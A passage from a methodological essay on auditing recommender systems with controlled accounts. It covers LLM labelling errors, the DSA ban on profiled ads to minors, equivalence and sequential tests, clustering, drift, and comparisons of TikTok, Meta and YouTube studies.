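If r and f are the same for both groups, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (r − f), so these errors make an effect look smaller. Kaplan and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, which recognised only 79% of the cooking videos that human raters had identified (r). Their accuracy figures imply that it mislabelled about 1% of other videos as cooking (f). They measured 44.5% cooking videos for the account with a cooking history and 8.5% for one without it, a gap of 36 points. Correcting for the errors gives roughly 56% and 10%, a gap of 46 points.

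Errors that differ between groups are more serious, because they can produce a difference where none exists. Suppose an adult's feed and a teenager's feed each contain 20% commercial videos. If the model detects 90% of those videos in the adult's feed but only 70% in the teenager's, perhaps because it misses slang and in-jokes, the auditor measures 18% and 14%. The platform then appears to protect minors, even though it treats both accounts alike.

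Rare items cause a further problem. If 1% of videos are hidden advertisements, and the model flags 90% of those and 5% of ordinary videos, it will flag about 5.9% of all videos, and about five in six of the flagged videos will be ordinary.

Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify the political videos and accepted the majority verdict. A majority vote corrects a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that the models share. A Democrat was president in 2024, so if all three tended to classify ordinary criticism of the government as anti-Democratic, they would exaggerate the skew that the team reported. To check the classifications, three political science students independently labelled 500 transcripts. Such a check can detect this bias only if it compares the errors for each party separately, because a high overall accuracy could hide it. The models also worked only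 from English transcripts, which existed for 26% of the recommendations. The team therefore also examined samples of videos without transcripts, and judged the transcribed ones representative.

In some audits, the labels used to measure what an account is shown also determine which videos it engages with. Baumann and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide, from each video's description and hashtags, whether the account should engage. When the model failed to identify a gaming video, the account skipped it, which signalled a lack of interest in gaming, and the same mistake lowered the measured share of gaming videos. Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes, but when one label serves both purposes, any error still affects both the treatment and the measurement. Auditors can at least separate the two by relabelling the videos afterwards with a different model that uses the images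 as well as the text.

### Advertising that the law does not count

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used controlled accounts to test how TikTok treats minors. Article 28(2) of the DSA bans profiled advertising to minors, but Article 3(r) limits "advertisement" to messages that a platform presents in return for payment "specifically for promoting that information".

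Under the DSA, a lipstick video is an advertisement if a cosmetics company pays TikTok to show it. If the company instead pays an influencer to praise the lipstick, the influencer's video isn't an advertisement, because the money doesn't go to TikTok. Neither is a video that the company posts on its own account without paying TikTok to promote it. TikTok can recommend both to a 15-year-old based on her viewing history without breaching Article 28(2). Other EU law prohibits hidden marketing, whoever receives the money, but according to Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues it doesn't specifically require platforms to prevent such videos from being shown to minors based on profiling.

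The researchers created four pairs of TikTok accounts. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest, but one was aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The researchers kept the age gap narrow so that generational differences in taste would not affect the result. The accounts connected through Germany for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, with both accounts in a pair running at the same time. A language model sorted the videos into formal advertisements, which TikTok marks as such, commercial videos that their creators had labelled, commercial videos without a label, and everything else. The researchers dropped the fourth pair, which was interested in politics, because neither the model nor the human raters could classify its videos reliably. For the other three pairs, the model agreed with two human raters on about 90% of a sample of 113 videos.

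The researchers measured profiling as the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, minus the share of advertisements on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests.

| Interest | Formal ads shown to the minor / the adult | Minor's other commercial videos that matched the interest | Same topic among minors with other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 21 / 6 | 136 of 148 (92%) | 5 of 89 (6%) |
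| Fitness | 0 / 301 | 40 of 45 (89%) | 10 of 192 (5%) |
| Gaming | 7 / 208 | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0 of 193 (0%) |

The minors' accounts were shown 237 commercial videos outside the formal category, and creators had labeled only 14 of them. The rest looked like ordinary posts. The gap in the law therefore matters in practice, because most of the commercial content these accounts received fell outside the ban and closely followed their interests.

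A recommender that fills a gamer's feed with gaming videos will also deliver gaming promotions, even if it doesn't distinguish promotions from reviews. It therefore doesn't follow that TikTok targets commercial videos in the way it targets formal advertisements. The researchers describe the effect as five to eight times stronger than the profiling of adults through formal advertising, but that compares two different delivery systems. A better comparison would be with ordinary videos in the same feeds. If 60% of the ordinary videos but 93% of the commercial ones were about gaming, general personalisation would not fully explain the difference.

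The finding that TikTok complies with the ban on profiled formal advertising is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on only 28 formal advertisements seen by the three minors. If the model had misclassified just 1% of the minors' other videos as formal advertisements, that alone would have produced 24. Three of the gaming account's seven formal advertisements matched its interest, compared with two of 21 for the other minors. The researchers found this 33-point difference statistically significant but cautioned that the numbers are too small for a reliable inference. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08, and the data are compatible with both strong profiling and no profiling.

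There was also only one account for each age and interest, so the audit can't show how much two matching accounts would differ by chance. The contrast between 301 formal advertisements and none is so large that age is the likely reason. But we don't know whether a second 16-year-old with an interest in beauty would also have received more of them than her adult counterpart.

### Twenty days of advertising, worked through

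In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues propose a longer audit of the same ban. It would use one group of accounts for simulated users aged 14 to 17 and another for those aged 18 to 25, balanced by gender, EU country and interest, such as beauty, gaming or fitness. Each account would search for its interest and watch some of the results, then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor would count the advertisements that match each account's interest. If the count for minors is "not statistically significantly lower" than for adults, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

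A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference, because the audit may have been too small to detect one.

In this hypothetical example, a platform obeys the law. It profiles adults, so 19% of the advertisements they see match their interest. It doesn't profile minors, so only 9% match, by chance. These shares resemble what Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues measured for the adult fitness account and the adults with other interests. The example also assumes that the share varies between identically treated accounts with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. This is plausible because, at the rate in their audit, a minor would see only about 19 formal advertisements in 20 days, and chance alone would then produce a standard deviation of almost seven points.

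Under the proposed rule, an audit with three accounts per age group would wrongly find this platform in breach 73% of the time, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. With ten accounts per group the figure is 41%, and with 30 it is 6%. This risk approaches 95% as the number of accounts falls, so an auditor who wanted to find a breach could make that result more likely by running a smaller, cheaper audit.

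Using more accounts doesn't fix the rule, because adults are the wrong comparison group. A platform that profiled neither group would show both the same share of matching advertisements, so it would fail even a very large audit. Another platform might profile minors slightly less than adults, so that 14% of minors' advertisements matched, compared with 19% of adults'. It would pass a large audit because the minors' share would be significantly lower.

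The right comparison is with minors who have given the platform no particular interest to work with. These accounts state the same ages and run at the same times and places, but they watch an equal number of videos chosen at random. For each topic, the auditor calculates

d = share of matching ads for interested minors − share on the same topic for minors without an interest

If the platform doesn't profile minors, d should be close to zero. It will never be exactly zero in a real audit, so the auditor has to decide beforehand on an equivalence margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. Five points would be a reasonable start because it is half the effect that Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues found for the adult fitness account. The auditor then calculates a 90% confidence interval for d, which corresponds to a 5% risk of error at each end of the margin.

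If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, the audit supports a finding of compliance. If it lies entirely above +5, the auditor can report profiling. An interval entirely below −5 also needs an explanation, because a platform that steers beauty advertisements away from girls who like beauty is using their interests too. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Accounts per group | Matching ads, with / without an interest | Difference (d) | 90% interval | Conclusion |
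|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% / 8.8% | +0.8 | −8.0 to +9.6 | Undecided |
| 100 | 9.6% / 8.8% | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 | No profiling beyond the margin |
| 100 | 19.0% / 8.8% | +10.2 | +7.4 to +13.0 | Profiling |

A small audit now ends without a verdict, which removes the incentive to run one. The number of accounts needed in each group follows from the standard deviation s and the margin Δ:

n = 2 × s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

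The 1.645 reflects the 5% risk of error, and the 1.282 gives a platform that doesn't profile at all an 80% chance of passing. With s = 12 and Δ = 5, the auditor needs 99 accounts per group, or 198 in total. If the same share of runs failed as in the election audit, the auditor would have to start about 350 accounts.

The adult accounts are still useful for checking whether the test can detect profiling. Profiling adults for advertising is generally legal, so the auditor can expect to find it when comparing adults with and without an interest. If no difference appears among adults either, the accounts' activity may not have conveyed their interests, and the audit can't show that the platform doesn't profile minors for advertising.

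Accounts without an interest can be hard to keep active. TikTok removed those that Baumann and colleagues tried to use, although Ibrahim and colleagues kept neutral accounts running in Georgia. Accounts of minors with other interests could serve as the comparison instead, as they did in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, but they tend to exaggerate the effect. If a platform profiles gamers, gaming advertisements reduce the share of beauty advertisements in their feeds, so a girl interested in beauty looks more heavily targeted by comparison than she is.

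Even a clear difference wouldn't show how the platform produced it. An advertiser might have paid to appear next to gaming videos, regardless of who was watching. The gamer would then see more gaming advertisements because the recommender had used her history to show her more gaming videos. Lawyers could argue about whether that is advertising based on profiling.

They could also argue about the margin, because Article 28(2) doesn't permit even a small amount of profiling, and a platform that knew the margin could stay just below it. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would leave less room for this, but the auditor would then need 395 accounts per group instead of 99.

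## Repeating the measurement over time

An audit with 395 accounts per group could show fairly precisely whether a platform profiled minors for advertising during the 20 days it ran, but it would provide no evidence about the following month. Although more accounts reduce the uncertainty about one period, the auditor has to measure again to find out whether the answer has changed.

### A large experiment on one autumn

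An experiment describes only the system that was running at the time, even if it involves real users and the platform's cooperation. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. A random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a feed in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept the normal ranked feed. The chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy content but hardly changed users' attitudes. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, so the ranking seemed to protect people from misinformation.

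Meta changed the ranked feed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate dataset from Meta, the paper estimates that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

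Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. It makes the two groups of users alike and ensures that a dramatic week in the news affects both, but Meta altered one of the two feeds being compared.

If the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown roughly 0.591 / 0.76 = 78% as much of it as the chronological feed, a reduction of 22% instead of 41%. If the changes affected only the 51 of the experiment's 91 days that fell after 2 November, the reduction would be about 32%. So the ordinary ranking probably still showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but between a fifth and nearly half of the 41% reduction may have come from temporary measures. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy content differently from the original team, and a surge in false election claims could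 have hidden part of the drop.

*Science* published their criticism with an editorial warning that Meta's emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is correct, but few readers would have inferred from it that the system changed halfway through the study.

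The dispute has since widened to include the independence of the research. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who were members of the project, defended it in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* against the charge that it let its industry partners control the coding of variables. Critics responded in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. This seems to me the stronger complaint, because it holds even if the researchers were entirely independent.

 

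Weekly results for both groups would have shown whether the gap widened after 3 November. A public record of changes to the ranking would also have helped. As Bagchi and colleagues note, the researchers registered their plans in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, and a company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed during the study. A platform could do the same for a yearly audit if it knew the dates, which is a good reason to spread measurements over the year without announcing them.

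Nobody can now rerun the Meta experiment on the system of 2020. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, points out that it took place before Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, so the results already described a past system when they were published. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, reached a different result on another platform. They randomly assigned X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023, and found that switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction. The two studies covered different platforms, years and users, so their results don't contradict each other, and neither describes a feed in 2026.

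### What happened when researchers repeated TikTok audits

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Matej Mosnar and seven colleagues at a Slovak research institute tried to repeat two audits, published in 2022 and 2024, that had measured how location, watching, liking and following affect the TikTok feed. Repeating them took roughly nine person-months over five months.

Some of the obstacles came from the earlier studies. One team had published incomplete code, so Mosnar's team had to work out the structure of a missing database. The link to the other team's code no longer worked. The papers omitted details such as how long an account watched each video. In some scenarios, accounts had spent less time watching videos that matched their supposed interests than watching other videos. The 2022 audit had used a sports event that was long over.

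TikTok caused other difficulties. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream. The structure of its web pages changed several times during the project and differed between countries, so the team constantly had to repair its software. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. Poor proxy servers may have been the cause, since some were not in the country the provider advertised.

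When the team finally ran its accounts in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the older of the two audits, several findings had changed:

| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are the feeds of two identically treated accounts? | 35% on average | 10–11% on average |
| Which action affects the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching |
| Does watching beyond 75% of a video matter? | Hardly | Yes, strongly at four times the video's length |
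| What share of videos matches the account's interests? | 30–50% | About 36% |

The team also repeated some of its own scenarios with new accounts within a short period and found no significant differences. Some of the older findings, however, no longer held after three and a half years. Without measurements in between, nobody can tell whether such a finding typically holds for two months or two years.

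The reasons for the changes are equally uncertain. The earlier teams had not released the videos their accounts received, so Mosnar's team could not separate a change in the algorithm from a change in the content. The team's method may also have made following appear to have less effect, because TikTok's records for most of the accounts contained no likes or follows. These were also missing from the records of ordinary accounts that used only the website.

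The new ranking of actions also rests on little data. Most scenarios used a single pair of accounts, and the evidence for the effect of watching is that the similarity between feeds fell by one or two percentage points. The replication gives good reason to distrust old audits, but weaker evidence for its new findings.

### Telling noise, account differences and drift apart

Suppose an auditor finds that diet videos make up 10% of the feeds of a group of teenage accounts in March and 18% in April. Some of the difference may be noise, because a feed varies by chance from one session to the next. Some may come from lasting differences between accounts, if the auditor used new ones in April. The rest may be drift, which includes changes in the model and in the supply of videos.

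Repeated measurements help separate these causes because each produces a different pattern. If an account's figure moves up and down around 10% from day to day, the variation is noise. If one account stays near 5% for weeks while an identically treated one stays near 15%, the accounts differ in some lasting way. If all the accounts rise in the same week, the cause must be something they share, such as a new model or a wave of new videos. If a quarter of them jump together while the rest stay the same, the company is probably running an A/B test or introducing a new version in stages.

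A fixed panel uses the same accounts in every wave, so lasting differences between accounts cancel out when the auditor calculates the change. Suppose the standard deviation is eight percentage points between accounts and six points within each account across waves. With 20 accounts, the 95% margin of error for a change between two waves is about 3.7 points. With 20 new accounts in each wave, the margin is 6.2 points, and the auditor would need 56 accounts per wave to match the panel.

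However, the panel's accounts get older. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes a panel that watched 25 videos on its assigned topics, waited a day, and then used the "For You" feed for an hour a day over 15 days. The topics included US politics, vaccines, climate change and the flat-earth theory, with cooking as a neutral interest. KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a report from the institute behind the replication study, explains how the researchers divided the viewing into half-hour blocks and fitted a trend line. One of their measures compares the polarising topic with cooking:

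score = (polarising videos − cooking videos) / (polarising videos + cooking videos)

A score of +1 means that all these videos were on the polarising topic, and −1 that they were all about cooking. For accounts interested in politics, TikTok strongly favoured the political videos. For the topics associated with misinformation, it tended to steer accounts towards cooking. The researchers call such changes "personalisation drift", but they may result entirely from each account's growing history, with no change to the model. If all the accounts in a panel start on the same day, auditors cannot separate this effect from changes in the system.

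Using new accounts in each wave solves that problem if they all follow the same script and the auditor measures them at the same age. These accounts can reveal a change in how the platform treats new users, such as the 26-point difference between Baumann and colleagues' gaming accounts from June and those from later in the summer, but not how an update affects someone with three years of history. Lasting differences between the accounts also make small changes harder to detect.

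An auditor can separate the effects of drift and ageing by combining the two designs. Suppose that between March and April, diet videos rise from 10% to 18% in the panel, while the share shown to week-old accounts rises from 10% to 14%. If drift affects old and new accounts equally, it caused four points of the panel's eight-point rise, and ageing caused the other four.

The auditor still needs to know whether people simply uploaded more diet videos. In *TubeStats and TokStats*, Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) develop ways to draw random samples of YouTube and TikTok videos without the companies' help. Every video has an identifier, so a program can try random identifiers until it finds videos that exist. On YouTube, this takes only hours because of a quirk in the search engine. On TikTok, the first half of the identifier encodes the time of posting. The program picks a random second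 and tries tens of thousands of combinations for the other half, so a full sample takes months.

If diet videos grew from 2% to 2.8% of uploads between March and April, their share rose by 40%, as it did among new accounts (from 10% to 14%), and the auditor would have little reason to suspect the ranking. If their share of uploads stayed at 2%, a change in the ranking would be a much more plausible explanation, though changes in other users' behaviour could also have pushed diet videos up.

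Uploads are only a rough guide to the videos a recommender chooses from, because hardly anyone watches most of them. According to Zheng and colleagues, a YouTube video with 150 views ranks in the 68th percentile by views. Weighting the sample by views would bring it closer to what people watch, but views partly result from the recommendations that the auditor wants to explain. The samples also lack videos deleted before the program looked for them, and YouTube increasingly blocks automated requests. TikTok's official research tool may be no better. In a test that the researchers cite, more than 55% of the videos from its "random" function had been posted on a Saturday.

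| Design | What it can detect | What it can't separate or show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel | Small changes in the feeds of existing accounts | Ageing and drift |
| New accounts in each wave | Drift in the treatment of new users | Effects on users with long histories |
| Random sample of content | Changes in what people upload | Changes in the ranking |

### Why 6,000 videos can count as 99

Auditors often report how many videos they collected, but videos from the same feed resemble one another. One measure of this resemblance is the within-account correlation, ρ, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between accounts. It ranges from 0, where an account's videos are as informative as independent draws, to 1, where they all have the same measured value and one video per account would be enough.

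If each account sees m videos, the *design effect* is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the result. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard formula, which applies to pupils in classes as well as to videos in feeds:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Suppose 20 accounts see 300 videos each, with a correlation of 0.2 between videos shown to the same account. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 299 = 60.8, so the 6,000 videos carry as much information as about 99 independent ones (6,000 / 60.8). If 10% of the 6,000 videos are about dieting, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points, not the 0.8 points that an auditor who ignored the clustering would report.

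| Accounts | Videos per account | Total videos | Equivalent independent videos | Margin of error for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 99 | 5.9 points |
| 20 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 100 | 5.9 points |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 288 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 30 | 6,000 | 882 | 2.0 points |

Collecting ten times as many videos from the same 20 accounts barely reduces the margin of error, because the equivalent number of independent videos can never exceed the number of accounts divided by ρ, which here is 100. Spreading the original 6,000 videos over 200 accounts cuts the margin to a third. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* similarly reports that, in a national health survey, visiting more places is more efficient than examining more people in each.

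A correlation of 0.2 is at the upper end of the usual range in educational research, but a much smaller one can matter when each account watches many videos. Baumann and colleagues' food accounts averaged 52% food videos with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, which implies a correlation of only about 0.04. Even so, the 2,600 videos on one account would count as about 25 independent videos.

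An audit budget should therefore go mainly to accounts. If setting up an account costs a certain amount and each video adds a smaller amount, the most efficient number of videos per account is

m = √[(cost per account / cost per video) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

At €10 per account and one cent per video, with ρ = 0.2, the best number of videos per account is about 63. The auditor has to count these after the account has built up its history, and include the cost of that warm-up in the cost of the account. Judging by Baumann and colleagues' results, 200 new accounts with 30 videos each would give a precise estimate of a feed that TikTok had barely begun to personalise.

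Hourly measurements of the same videos and accounts are clustered, and ignoring this can make a chance difference look like overwhelming evidence. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) recorded the public view counts of political videos every hour from 3 to 28 April 2026 to test whether TikTok suppressed one side in each of three political controversies. On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, a test that treated every hourly record as independent found a difference in reach with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. A test that compared creators' accounts instead gave a p-value of 0.81.

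A video's view count usually changes little in an hour. Records of the same video had a correlation of 0.98, so the 173,050 records on the three topics carried the information of about 960 videos, which came from only a few dozen accounts. To check the tests, the researchers randomly assigned accounts to the two sides 3,000 times, so any difference was due to chance. The test on hourly records still found a significant difference 95% of the time, while the test on accounts found one 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

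TikTok may still have treated the two sides differently, because the study had 25 accounts on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and 31 on Donald Trump, enough to rule out large differences in reach but not moderate ones. The two sides also differed in size and language. But the calculation shows that measuring hourly added almost no information about the difference between the sides.

KInIT reports that its audit of advertising to minors used a test for proportions, which treats each advertisement as an independent draw. If advertisements shown to the same account had a correlation of 0.2, the 301 formal advertisements shown to the adult fitness account would count as only about five independent ones. The researchers could not estimate the correlation because they had only one account per group.

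### Checking every week without raising false alarms

An auditor who collects data all year will want to check the results before the year ends, because waiting makes little sense if a platform is harming teenagers. But each check is another chance to mistake noise for a finding.

Suppose the auditor runs new accounts every week and tests each wave at the usual 5% level. Even if the platform complies all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Testing all the data collected so far each week, instead of only the newest wave, reduces the chance to about 32%, because successive tests share data. To keep it to at most 5%, the auditor could use a significance level of 0.05 / 52, or about 0.1%, for each test. However, this makes real breaches harder to detect, and the auditor has to fix the number of tests in advance.

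*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that lets auditors check the results as often as they like. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. If it treats them alike, the game is fair and no betting strategy makes money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then shows that the gambler's wealth has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. The auditor can therefore check after every bet and report a breach as soon as it does, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

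Applied to the ban on profiled advertising to minors, each bet could use a new pair of accounts of the same age. A coin toss decides which account gets an interest in beauty. After each pair, the auditor updates the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (share of beauty ads with the interest − share without it)]

λ is the size of the bet, which the auditor must choose before seeing the result. Say λ is 0.5. If the first pair shows 30% and 10%, the wealth grows to €1.10. If the second shows 5% and 15%, it shrinks by 5% to about €1.05. Chugg and colleagues let an algorithm adjust λ to the earlier results, so that the gambler can learn which way to bet.

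A test that can be stopped at any time needs more data than a conventional one. Suppose the true gap is ten points and the accounts vary with a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the earlier advertising example. With λ fixed at 0.5, the wealth would typically reach €20 after about 66 pairs. A conventional test would need only about 18 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, but the auditor could analyse the data only once. With a gap of 30 points, the betting test would typically finish after about 22 pairs.

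The auditor should not bet on the same pair of accounts every week, because one account might receive more beauty advertisements for an accidental reason, such as its A/B test group. The auditor would then keep winning even though the platform didn't profile anyone. Betting separately on each video in a feed would cause the same problem.

Chugg and colleagues also extend the method to systems that change over time and to tests that allow a tolerable difference, such as the five-point margin in the advertising example. They tested it on credit, census and insurance data, including cases where a company retrains its model. Recommenders are harder to test because of the feedback loop, but using new, randomly assigned pairs avoids much of this problem. If the gambler never reaches €20, that doesn't prove the platform complies, so a finding of compliance still requires the equivalence test.

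### Testing whether a user control keeps its effect

Repeated measurement can also show whether a control such as "Not Interested" still works after two weeks. The European Commission's case against TikTok includes a finding that this button loses its effect.

The auditor could start with pairs of accounts that have the same cooking history, ideally clones. On the first day, one account in each pair marks cooking videos as "Not Interested" and the other skips them. Both then follow the same neutral script, such as watching every video for ten seconds. Any later difference between the groups should come from the button. If the accounts went back to watching cooking videos, the auditor would instead be testing whether an earlier request outweighs new behaviour.

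Suppose the auditor measures these shares of cooking videos:

| Day | Skipped only | Pressed the button | Reduction due to the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 5% | 69% |
| 7 | 12% | 4% | 67% |
| 14 | 12% | 9% | 25% |

By day 7, the gap between the groups has narrowed from 11 points to 8, but only because cooking videos have become rarer for everyone. The button still removes about two-thirds of them at that point, but by day 14 most of its effect is gone.

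Scrolling through videos to measure the feed can itself change it. To avoid this, the auditor can inspect upcoming videos, as Kaplan and colleagues did, or use separate pairs for each day of measurement, which takes more resources.

The number of pairs limits what the auditor can conclude. If the difference within a pair varies with a standard deviation of 14 points, as the noise floor for food accounts suggests, 30 pairs give a margin of error of about five points. A gap of three points on day 14 could then mean that the effect is gone or that most of it remains. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points takes about 120 pairs. Clones may vary less, in which case fewer pairs would be enough.

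The audit criteria must also specify how much of the effect should remain. Kaplan and colleagues warn that a measurable change may still fall short of what users expect. Someone who asks not to see gambling videos might consider even a lasting 69% reduction a failure.

The auditor should start a new batch of pairs each week instead of starting them all on the same day. If all the pairs start together and TikTok retrains its model two weeks later, the auditor can't tell whether the button's effect faded with time or the retraining weakened it. With weekly batches, fading would appear about two weeks after each batch starts, while retraining would weaken the effect in every batch on the same date.

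## Whether simulated accounts show what real users see

An auditor can track a recommender all year by starting new accounts every week, but the accounts still only follow a script. An account might be scripted to watch every diet video to the end and skip everything else, which few people do. Critics therefore object that controlled accounts show what a recommender can do but not what people commonly receive.

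In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on hundreds of automated TikTok accounts it had programmed to linger on certain subjects. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), an account that lingered on sadness and depression received "a deluge of depressing content" in less than half an hour. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such "rabbit hole". AlgorithmWatch praises the investigation but warns that an automated account's experience may differ so much from a person's that the results mean little.

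Solarova and colleagues favour these audits but admit in *Beyond the Checkbox* that auditors write their scripts by intuition and that the simulated behaviour is inauthentic. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, where each simulated account had a single interest, they point out that real teenagers usually have several that overlap.

How closely a simulated account must match real users depends on what the auditor wants to establish. Suppose an account watches every diet video, and diet videos soon make up 60% of its feed. This shows that such a feed is possible. To establish how common it is, the auditor also needs to know how many people behave like the account, and to establish whether the recommender caused it, what the same person would have seen under a different ranking.

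The average exposure of all users combines two quantities:

average exposure = sum of (share of users with a behaviour × exposure that the behaviour leads to)

| Behaviour | Share of teenagers | Diet videos in their feeds | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch every diet video | 2% | 60% | 1.2 points |
| Watch some of them | 18% | 12% | 2.2 points |
| Skip them | 80% | 2% | 1.6 points |

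In this invented example the average is 5%. Controlled accounts can estimate the exposure for each behaviour, but only data about real people can show how common each behaviour is. A headline figure of 60% would be 12 times the average, but it would be correct for 2% of teenagers. On a platform with a million teenagers, that is 20,000 people, and an auditor looking for harm may care most about them.

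### How the answer about YouTube depended on the method

For several years, researchers disagreed about whether YouTube steered viewers towards political extremes. Their experiments only cover YouTube up to 2023, but they show that the answer can depend heavily on the choice of comparison.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used 100,000 controlled accounts in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, published in December 2023. Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds per video. The researchers recorded the homepage recommendations, then had each account start from one of the videos it had watched and follow the "up next" recommendations 20 times.

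The videos became only slightly more extreme along the way. For the very-right accounts, the average score rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to a peak of 2.5% at the tenth, but 36.1% of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

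Both figures can be right, because one counts recommendations and the other counts accounts. The paper's totals average about 0.9 problematic recommendations per account. If these had been distributed at random, about 60% of accounts would have received at least one. The actual share was lower, which means that some accounts received several and most received none.

These accounts always accepted the next recommendation. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click, so the 36.1% is not an estimate of how many YouTube users encountered such channels.

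*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) started from real people's viewing histories instead. The research firm Nielsen had recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers selected 125 histories of 120 videos each from these records, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right content, who were rare in the panel.

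For each history, four logged-in accounts watched the same first 60 videos. One account then continued with the videos the real person watched. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation in the sidebar, one a random recommendation from the sidebar, and one a random recommendation from the homepage. These three are called "counterfactual bots" because they show what would have happened if the person had stopped choosing videos and followed YouTube's recommendations.

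On average, the other accounts watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to copying a moderate person's viewing. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90 videos.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that individual preferences mostly determine what people watch. But a real person's viewing history also reflects earlier recommendations. Suppose a man discovers a far-right channel through a recommendation and then watches it every day. The experiment attributes his later visits to preference, although YouTube introduced him to the channel. It therefore compares people already influenced by recommendations with simulated accounts that always follow new ones. It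 doesn't show what he would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Haroon's audit, the first homepage recommendation was very right in 65.5% of cases for accounts that had watched only very-right videos, and in 24.1% for accounts with a centrist history. The very-right accounts' figure is 41 points higher than the centrists', but about 35 points lower than the 100% in their own watch history. A critic can use the first comparison to say that YouTube reinforces political leanings, and a defender can use the second to say that it moderates them.

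Technical choices can also change an audit's results. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, varied one choice at a time while running matching accounts in parallel. They trained each account on 32 videos, either popular or obscure, then played one starting video before following recommendations. Replacing the starting video changed the popularity of the recommendations more than replacing all 32 training videos did.

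The results also varied with the number of steps. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, and those at the tenth came from fewer channels. Depending on where they stopped, auditors might report that YouTube promotes mainstream videos or that its recommendations drift into niches.

Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing bias in YouTube's algorithm, while a 2023 audit by Ibrahim and others found that it leaned left. Chandio and colleagues suggest that the contradiction may come from differences in login method, watching time and starting videos. But they found no significant effect of login method or watching time, so only the starting videos are a good candidate.

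However, their test of whether logging in matters used only four sets of recommendations per condition, too few to rule out a difference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did find a difference between logged-in and logged-out browsing in their trials. This leaves some doubt about whether Haroon's 100,000 accounts, none of which were logged in, show what real users see.

### Making controlled accounts more lifelike

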